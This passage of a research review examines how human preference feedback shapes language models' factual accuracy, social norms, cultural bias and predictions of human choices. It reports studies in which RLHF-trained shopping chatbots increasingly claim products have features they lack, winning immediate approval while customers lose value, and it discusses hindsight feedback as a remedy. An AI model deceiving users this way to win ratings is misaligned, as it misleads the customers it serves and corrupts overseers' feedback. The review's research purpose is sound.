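Rewriting the explanations in simpler language or as numbered steps had mixed effects. Making a model sound unsure when its confidence was low barely helped, because the confidence measures didn't identify the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that people would use hedges well if they were in the right places. When researchers who knew the correct answers added hedges only to wrong statements, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made no significant difference.

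### Helping raters check

If a model can't point out its own errors, raters need another source of information. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in an explanation and mark the doubtful ones. This raised *v* on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three small models they tried.

Jain and colleagues tested such help on people. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But it did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. Using its verdicts when it was confident and human votes otherwise raised accuracy to 89.3%.

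On those difficult sentences, people did best when they saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, and combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy across the whole set. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Warnings that the AI might be mistaken didn't prevent this.

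Once the raters had improved with practice, the quotations no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that gives new raters AI assistance would have to keep testing whether it still helps them.

OpenAI trained models to criticize code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

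Giving the whole task to an AI rater creates a different problem, because the rater can make the right choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) examined two AI raters that explain their choices, and used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge their reasons. The raters' rate of correct choices with unsound reasons ranged from 20% to 62%, depending on the rater and the test. A model trained on such choices may learn to produce whatever the AI rater was actually responding to.

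Checking individual claims also misses answers that mislead without containing a false statement. An adviser could say that a fund "has historically shown strong returns" without mentioning that it is very risky. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, and the customer would learn of the risk only after losing money.

### Judging after the consequences

People are bad at noticing that an adviser is unreliable if they never learn whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation or for the wrong answer in every one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always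 been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. Most raters also go on to the next pair of answers without learning whether they were right.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies what this does to a model in a simulated online shop, where a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer sees at most their prices and has to ask about the rest. The researchers trained small Llama models on about 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and judged the chatbot, so the training labels didn't come from people.

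When the simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable product by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0. By the end of training on immediate feedback, the average score was below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

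In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what these chatbots told customers, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. They controlled what information the chatbot had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's data showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
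|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims to customers. The index is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. (A model that lied consistently would also score 0, because it would have to keep track of the truth.) The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The model seems to have kept much of its information about the products but relied on it less when making claims to customers. This resembles Laubrock's finding that post-training can change how far a model's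 answers reflect what it represents.

**Hindsight feedback.** The remedy in *RLHS* is to ask for the judgment after the customer has learned how the purchase turned out. To see why this helps, let *s* be a possible state of the facts and U(s) the value of the purchase in that state. Let b(s) be the rater's belief after reading the conversation, and p(s) the probability according to a simulation that ignores what the chatbot said. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

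on the spot: Σ b(s) × U(s)

in hindsight: Σ p(s) × U(s)

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, so a purchase is worth 1 if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K. If the claim leaves the rater 90% convinced, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but in hindsight it is worth −1. A more persuasive chatbot can raise the rater's confidence but not the probability that the television has 8K, so it gains nothing from the false claim when the rating is given in hindsight.

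Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation, but only 2.65 once they had learned whether their purchase met their needs. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback scored 3.69 and then 3.71. Training on hindsight instead of immediate feedback also raised the average value of people's choices from −0.16 to 0.43 and lowered the rate of regret from 64% to 23%. The ratings right after the conversation were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was better.

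Hindsight feedback works best when the outcome is clear and arrives soon. If a user asks about medieval history, there may never be an outcome. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance, though this should average out over many cases. Missed opportunities are harder to correct. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable television would never have found out. Simulating outcomes spares real people from bad purchases, but the model then learns any mistakes in the simulation. Outcomes were easy to simulate in the shop because the researchers had a complete list of every product's features.

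### Evidence that feedback can improve accuracy

Feedback can make a model more accurate when the reward depends on the facts. When Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for correct answers, correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often than after ordinary RLHF. The problem was therefore the judgments that the ordinary reward imitated, not reinforcement learning itself.

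Hindsight feedback also had some effect outside shopping tasks. On a set of tests for invented information, where higher scores are better, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before the extra training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. All the extra training was about shopping, so the model may have learned a more general habit of sticking to the information it has.

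Ordinary preference labels can help too, especially when raters can easily see the error. InstructGPT's drop in invented information came in tasks where answers had to stick to a supplied text, so raters could check them without looking anything up. Fact-checking tools give raters a similar advantage on claims that require research. But Jain and colleagues measured only how accurate the labels became and didn't train a model on them, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a model's answers.

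## Does feedback teach social norms, and whose?

Human approval is an unreliable guide to facts, but it is close to the best evidence available about social norms, because norms depend on what people think. A rater who thinks a bridge opened in 1928 when it opened in 1932 would still be wrong if everyone agreed, but if nearly everyone in a town thinks it rude to phone after ten at night, then it is rude there. However, approval is evidence only about the people who gave it, and it adds little if a model has already learned the same norms from text.

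### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Current models predict everyday norms very well, at least for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviors, such as crying, flirting or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

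The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average rating for every scenario, then averaged its answers. They scored models and participants by their mean absolute error:

MAE = average over scenarios of |rating or estimate − group average|

If the group's average for crying on a bus is 4.5, someone who rates it 7 is off by 2.5 on that scenario. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 on average, less than any of the 555 participants. Three newer models, tested in August 2025, did nearly as well.

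| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since participants could give only whole numbers. Even so, the models had an easier task because they predicted the average rating, while participants gave their own. Someone who doesn't mind crying on a bus but knows that most people do would give it a high rating and count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not their personal taste.

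In the same group's follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people also estimated the averages, which addressed this objection more directly. Six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme estimates, as if each behavior were simply right or wrong.

The models tend to make the same mistakes. Americans gave reading in church about 6.5, but three of the four models put it below 5. The participants may have had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models' ratings may reflect reading a novel. All four models underrated mumbling at the movies, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Because of these shared errors, averaging several models' estimates barely helped in the follow-up. Averaging people's estimates helped a lot, and combining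 people with models worked best. Human judgments can improve on a model that predicts norms better than most individuals do, because people make different mistakes.

### Differences between ninety societies

The United States may be the easiest case, since so much internet text comes from there. For the Global Study of Everyday Norms, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, which placed 15 behaviors in 10 situations, such as bargaining in a restaurant or kissing in a public park. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

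For each scenario, they compared the model's estimates with the survey averages on the size and pattern of the differences between societies. For size, they divided the standard deviation of the estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. For pattern, they calculated the correlation between the two. Suppose three societies rate a behavior 0, 1 and 2. A model that estimates 0.8, 1 and 1.2 gets the pattern right, with a correlation of 1, but its differences are a fifth of the true size. A model that estimates 2, 1 and 0 gets the size right but reverses the pattern, with a correlation of −1.

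| Model | Size of differences (1 is correct) | Correlation across societies | Respondents with a larger error than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 58% |

All four models made societies look far too similar and were poor at identifying which ones were stricter about a given behavior. Allowing for noise in the survey and in the models' answers improved these figures only slightly. The last column is an average over the 90 societies, and results varied widely among them. GPT-5 beat 94% of respondents in one society and 5% in another.

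The models' estimates still tracked norms abroad closely. Within a single society, their correlations with the survey averages across the 150 scenarios were 0.83 to 0.87. Much of what people find acceptable is similar everywhere, so a model can do well on this measure without learning what is particular to a place.

The models captured differences between societies much better for some behaviors than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for behaviors that respondents saw as potentially vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behavior. This would fit Bisk and colleagues' observation that people rarely write down what they assume everyone can see, though 15 behaviors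 are too few to be sure.

Prompting in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the estimated differences larger, though still too small. When the researchers tried every combination of four societies and their four languages, the extra variation moved closer to the survey in two models but not in the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes comparing them an especially clear test. No model reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

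When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the default ratings were less close to what Americans had said in the survey, where between 3 and 23 other societies were a better match.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings hardly improved the correlation between its predictions and those ratings.

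Models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) has a similar complication. It found that seven models were closer to opinion in the United States and Canada than in China, India and Indonesia, but they were also closer to countries whose opinions are near the world average.

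### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that predicts a norm correctly may not follow it. It might estimate how many people dislike unsolicited advice, then reply to a grieving user with a list of tips. It might also predict what a host expects and still advise a guest to ignore those expectations. Prediction tests don't measure whether a model follows norms or advises others to follow them. They also measure what people find appropriate, which can differ from what people do.

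*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested what models recommend when a norm conflicts with someone's wishes. In one scenario, guests at a dinner in India should wait for the host, but one of them wants to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, and neither choice counts as correct. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, which seems to miss the purpose of etiquette.

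A scenario's country affected the models' choices more than people's age or gender did. Models chose personal preferences over norms more often in Western and Latin American settings, and norms more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. This may reflect stereotypes or real differences in how strictly people enforce norms. Borah and colleagues also put the scenarios to people in five countries and found that they agreed with each other least when judging their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

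### Did post-training teach the norms?

Neither of the everyday-norm studies shows how much feedback contributed, because the researchers tested only post-trained models, not their base versions. Strimling and colleagues credit the models' success to statistical learning from language alone, but these models had probably also learned from demonstrations and preference labels. The models' default resemblance to America could also come from either pretraining or post-training.

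Borah and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of several open models. Post-training made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor norms. Post-training evidently changes how a model weighs norms against preferences, but not in a consistent direction. The direction might depend on whether developers reward respectful answers, which could strengthen norms, or doing what the user wants, which could weaken them. The comparison can't confirm this explanation because the models differ in many other ways.

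Other comparisons of base and post-trained models mostly concern opinions, which aren't norms but raise the same question of whose views a model adopts. An early paper, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some base and some tuned on human feedback. It measured how closely each model's spread of answers to opinion surveys matched that of Americans.

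Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries. They measured how closely each model's probabilities matched people's answers to 245 survey questions in each of seven countries, before and after post-training. In all the models they tested, post-training moved the answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was little relative change for Brazil, Germany and Australia.

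Post-training also helped some English speakers more than others. Ryan and colleagues asked models to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players. Training Mistral 7B on one set of demonstrations raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Later preference training made much less difference.

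These results are weaker evidence about human raters than they may seem, because GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for three of the four chat models. Only Llama 2 Chat used labels from people. A reward model's bias also doesn't always carry over to the language model trained with it. The Starling reward model scored nearly every other country below the United States on a set of questions about countries, but the language model trained with it did not show the same bias.

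**Demonstrations set the stance.** In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through each stage of post-training. They asked 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training on demonstrations changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Two datasets changed a small Llama model's answers on immigration, though neither was designed to teach a view on it. Training on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, where most of the relevant answers were neutral, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written examples, made the model more supportive.

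Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, although support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison. They attribute the generally small changes to the labels, which contained little information about values because the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style.

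To test this explanation, they created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now moved the model strongly toward the chosen side if it already leaned that way, and part of the way if it didn't. PPO still changed the model's stance little, probably because its penalty kept the model close to where it started. Preference labels can therefore teach a stance, but only if the answers being compared take different positions.

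### Who the raters are and what they see

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI's instructions also shaped their labels. Such instructions make labels more consistent, but they hide disagreements that would appear if raters used their own standards.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then had up to six conversations with language models, some of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to the rater's profile, so researchers can see who disagreed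 with whom.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among people in Africa. Preferences differed even when people asked the same thing. For example, religious and irreligious participants who asked whether God exists didn't all prefer the same kind of answer. No model satisfied most people. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it 45% of the time.

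Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly, and all-male groups tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that did slightly better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for people who weren't white.

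PRISM's participants were all English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated. Zhang, Milli and colleagues later built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The table compares both with a widely used dataset from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Raters per prompt |
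|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

A broad group of raters isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike. In Zhang and colleagues' example, someone who wants a mamey but can choose only between an apple and a banana will never reveal that preference. To see how serious this problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as secular versus traditional or religious values, or self-expression versus economic or physical security.

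People in every country varied widely, but nearly all the English answers from the 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of these sets included at least one with traditional values. That is about what we would expect if each answer independently had a 4% chance of being traditional (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want to hear that their faith will support them, but raters can't select that answer if the model never offers it.

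The models can write such answers, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, without saying which values, the average share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also had an AI judge label answers to PRISM's prompts according to one chosen set of values, then trained models on the labels. Training on ordinary answers, even from 21 different models, hardly increased how much the models expressed those values, but after training on the deliberately varied answers, the judge preferred the trained model's answers about 70% to 90% of the time. The models could already express these values, and feedback changed which ones they expressed by default.

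### How 60% of raters can decide 98% of answers

Suppose the raters now see a real choice. A user has lost a parent, answer A offers comfort without mentioning religion, and answer B mentions faith. If 60% of raters prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices with a difference in scores of

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the exact solution for RLHF sets the odds of A over B to

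exp(0.41 / β) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. By the same calculation, a small majority can lead a model to give the wrong date for a bridge, as in the earlier example. Here neither answer is wrong, but the 40% who prefer B will see it only about 2% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A when β = 1 | Model gives A when β = 0.1 |
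|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | More than 99.9% |

Setting β to 1, so that the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, would please fewer people, though it may seem fairer. If users have the same preferences as the raters, a model that gives A 98% of the time matches a random user's preference about 60% of the time. A model that gives A 60% of the time matches it only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it often gives B to people who want A. The underlying difficulty is that the model has no information about which kind of user it is answering.

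Real training may not reach the exact solution, so the 98% is best read as the target of training rather than a forecast for every model. Bhatia and colleagues found that a smaller β let PPO change a model's stances more, as the formula predicts, but found the opposite for DPO.

### Ways to represent more people

**Sampling more widely.** A broader group of raters can correct a misleading majority. Suppose 60% of a company's raters prefer A but only 45% of its users would. With the same β of 0.1, a model trained on the raters' labels would give A 98% of the time, while one trained on labels from a representative sample of users would give B 88% of the time. That serves more users, but the 45% who prefer A now usually get an answer they don't want.

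**Modeling groups separately.** Suppose the 60% majority for A comes from combining two groups. The first makes up 60% of users, and 90% of its members prefer A. The second makes up the other 40%, and 15% of its members prefer A (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6). A single model gives almost everyone A, so about 16% of the second group get the answer they prefer. If developers train a separate reward model for each group, the first group gets A and the second gets B, and the share of all users who get the answer they prefer rises from about 60% to 88%.

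Training separately for each group requires enough labels from every group, and many countries lack them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged. The method represents a country with four personas, written as prompts based on World Values Survey data, and reads the scores the model gives each answer option. The survey data may correct some of the model's mistaken ideas about a country, but the model still has to work out how each persona would judge a new case. Eriksson and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it can do this well for everyday norms.

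Countries are also a rough way to group people. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within all five countries they studied, and a religious Brazilian may have more in common with a religious American than with a secular neighbor. A model that treats everyone in a country alike could replace one majority's preferences with another's.

A model could instead learn what each user likes. PRISM and Community Alignment make this easier to study because they record which ratings came from the same person. The median participant contributed 6 conversations in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment. Personalization works well for tone, length and perhaps the religious content of a condolence message, because these mostly affect the reader.

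Personalization works less well for norms, because one person's preference can't change what others expect. A guest may dislike taking off their shoes, but their host may still expect it. A model that learns this preference and advises the guest to keep their shoes on satisfies the guest but may embarrass them at the door. Borah and colleagues call this over-personalizing. A better answer might tell the guest about the custom and suggest bringing clean slippers, which respects the preference without ignoring the norm.

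**Public deliberation.** All three approaches so far collect people's judgments one at a time. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the philosophical objections to this, including the concern that a preference may be fleeting or poorly informed. Combining preferences can also hide norms specific to a role. Nurses may emphasize caring for the whole patient and speaking up for the patient, while physicians emphasize an accurate diagnosis, so an average of their preferences might describe neither job well.

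The alternative is for the people concerned to discuss what a system should do and agree on standards for its particular use. Kirk and colleagues note that such discussions may reach different conclusions from individual ratings. People can hear objections, change their minds and accept a rule that isn't their first choice. The agreed standards would probably reach the model as written principles. Li also warns that deliberation depends on institutions to organize it. Communities with fewer resources may find it harder to take part, which could worsen the inequality that deliberation is supposed to reduce.

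### Is a preference label like social approval?

Norms can be understood as conventions that people uphold by approving of those who follow them and penalizing those who don't. A new employee may learn not to interrupt in meetings partly by watching colleagues and partly from the cold looks that follow an interruption. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats learning by watching as central. It describes people as somewhat like pretrained language models, in that they act by completing patterns they have absorbed, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one.

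This suggests that pretraining and demonstrations roughly resemble watching colleagues, while preference labels resemble the cold looks. In both cases, approval makes a kind of behavior more common without anyone stating the rule.

The resemblance is weaker when it comes to who does the judging. If a guest arrives at half past eight for a dinner at seven, the host has a spoiled meal and a reason to be annoyed. A rater who reads advice to arrive late suffers none of this, and may not belong to a community where lateness matters. Bisk and colleagues worried about this gap when they objected to scoring language apart from its effects on people. Raters can imagine the host's reaction, but they are then predicting a norm from outside, which current models can also do.

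Raters also usually choose the answer they prefer, and people may prefer an answer they know is inappropriate, such as a witty reply that mocks a colleague. Participants in both everyday-norm surveys instead rated how appropriate a behavior was, which is closer to asking about the norm itself. Developers who want a model to learn norms could ask raters how appropriate each answer is and, separately, which one they prefer.

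Social disapproval also comes in different forms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that social intelligence includes anticipating who will enforce a norm and how, for example by public shaming or imprisonment. The paper calls these expectations metanorms. A preference label records which answer a rater preferred, but not whether the other answer's fault would draw mild disapproval or end a friendship. Ratings on a scale can express some of this, and written explanations can express more. Raters explained their choices in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons, but a standard reward model learns only from the choices.

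Finally, people can argue back when others disapprove of them, and norms change when enough people do. Preference labels, however, record what raters thought at the time. To test whether models could recognize changes in norms, Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate present norms and those of twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with two surveys. Always guessing that a behavior had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, but the other three models were right for only 46% to 52%. If models can't reliably tell how norms have shifted, developers will need new judgments from people to keep up.

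## Does feedback help a model know what people will actually do?

People often do things they wouldn't recommend. Someone who believes in forgiveness, for example, may still get even with a partner who cheats. Post-trained models predict everyday American norms very accurately, but those tests measured what people find appropriate. Preference labels also record approval, since a rater picks the better answer rather than the more typical one. Training on these labels could make a model worse at predicting what people do when that differs from what they endorse.

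*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and post-trained models predict what people do. It used 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game, and the researchers counted how often each model in a pair did better.

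| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of some money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits even from bad products | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two options to choose in each of ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

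Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. The people had all played against language models without knowing it. In the matrix games, the instructions said only that the opponent might be a person or a machine.

To get a prediction, the researchers gave a model the rules, the game so far and the beginning of an answer that the next word would complete. They then compared the probabilities of the possible words. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the prediction was

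p = P(accept) / [P(accept) + P(reject)]

If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its predicted probability of acceptance was 0.6 (0.54 divided by their sum, 0.90). The researchers calculated the correlation between these predictions and people's choices, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

The base models' correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 in the games where they did well. These results are better than they sound, because even exact acceptance rates don't show which individuals will accept. For example, if people accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in four equally common situations, a model that predicted these rates exactly would still have a correlation of only about 0.45.

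The 235 comparisons are about half of the 480 possible. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model gave the allowed words less than 80% of its probability on average, or in which both correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won, 380 to 100, but the result was less lopsided.

### Checking the prompts

The format of a prompt could favor one kind of model. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format, plain text for base models and a marked-up conversation for post-trained ones. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both kinds got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the conversation format, which the base models had never been trained on.

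A post-trained model might also have given its own choice instead of predicting a person's, so the researchers tried other prompt wordings for bargaining and negotiation. With a prompt to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 to 3. With a prompt to play selfishly, they won 100 to 6. Across the ten wordings that gave usable results, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

### Why retaliation is hard to predict

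One of the matrix games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, two players who keep cooperating earn 30 points each, compared with 10 each for two who keep defecting.

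Suppose Ann and her opponent both cooperate in the first round. In the second, Ann cooperates again but her opponent defects, so she gets no points. Many people in Ann's position would defect in the third round, either to punish the opponent or to avoid being cheated again. If Ann defects and her opponent cooperates, she gets 5 points and has to decide whether they are now even. Her next choice depends on what each of them has done and on how much she still resents the second round.

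A rater judging advice for Ann would probably prefer advice to give the opponent another chance over advice to take revenge. If training on such judgments also affects a model's predictions, the model will expect too much cooperation in the third round. Its first-round predictions would be affected little, because there is nothing to avenge yet.

The results broadly fit this account. In the first three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, post-trained models won 20 of 32 comparisons, which could be chance. Base models won 93 of 116 in the middle rounds and 92 of 119 in the last three. In the persuasion game, base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 32 to 14 when the seller didn't. A seller who doesn't know the quality can't lie about it, so buyers have less reason to hold earlier claims against the seller.

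### Where post-trained models predict better

Post-trained models did better than base models in the first round of bargaining, by 61 to 32. They were also slightly ahead in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though these differences could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

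The researchers found the same reversal in 2,416 games that last only one round, covering about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. People's choices in these games followed game theory fairly well. The correlation between their choices and the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, was 0.62. Post-trained models' predictions also correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than base models' did, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28.

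The paper's appendix makes this result harder to interpret. In the one-round games, correlations with people's choices are near zero for both kinds of model and never above 0.16. Correlations this low are hard to reconcile with both models and people resembling the equilibrium. They also mean that a model may win a comparison with very little skill at predicting people's choices.

Post-trained models also won 62 to 28 at predicting people's choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7, each with a small consolation prize. Part of this advantage may come from understanding the question better. The correlation between the predictions of Google's Gemma 7B and people's choices rose from 0.12 to 0.61 after post-training. But several large Qwen models started out well and got worse, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, which fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

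Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions toward "normative" behavior, which makes them more accurate when people behave that way and less accurate when they don't. However, "normative" can mean either what people approve of or what game theory recommends. Raters tend to approve of cooperation and fairness, while game theory recommends defecting in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Evidence that a model's predictions have moved toward the game-theoretic equilibrium therefore doesn't show that they have moved toward what raters like.

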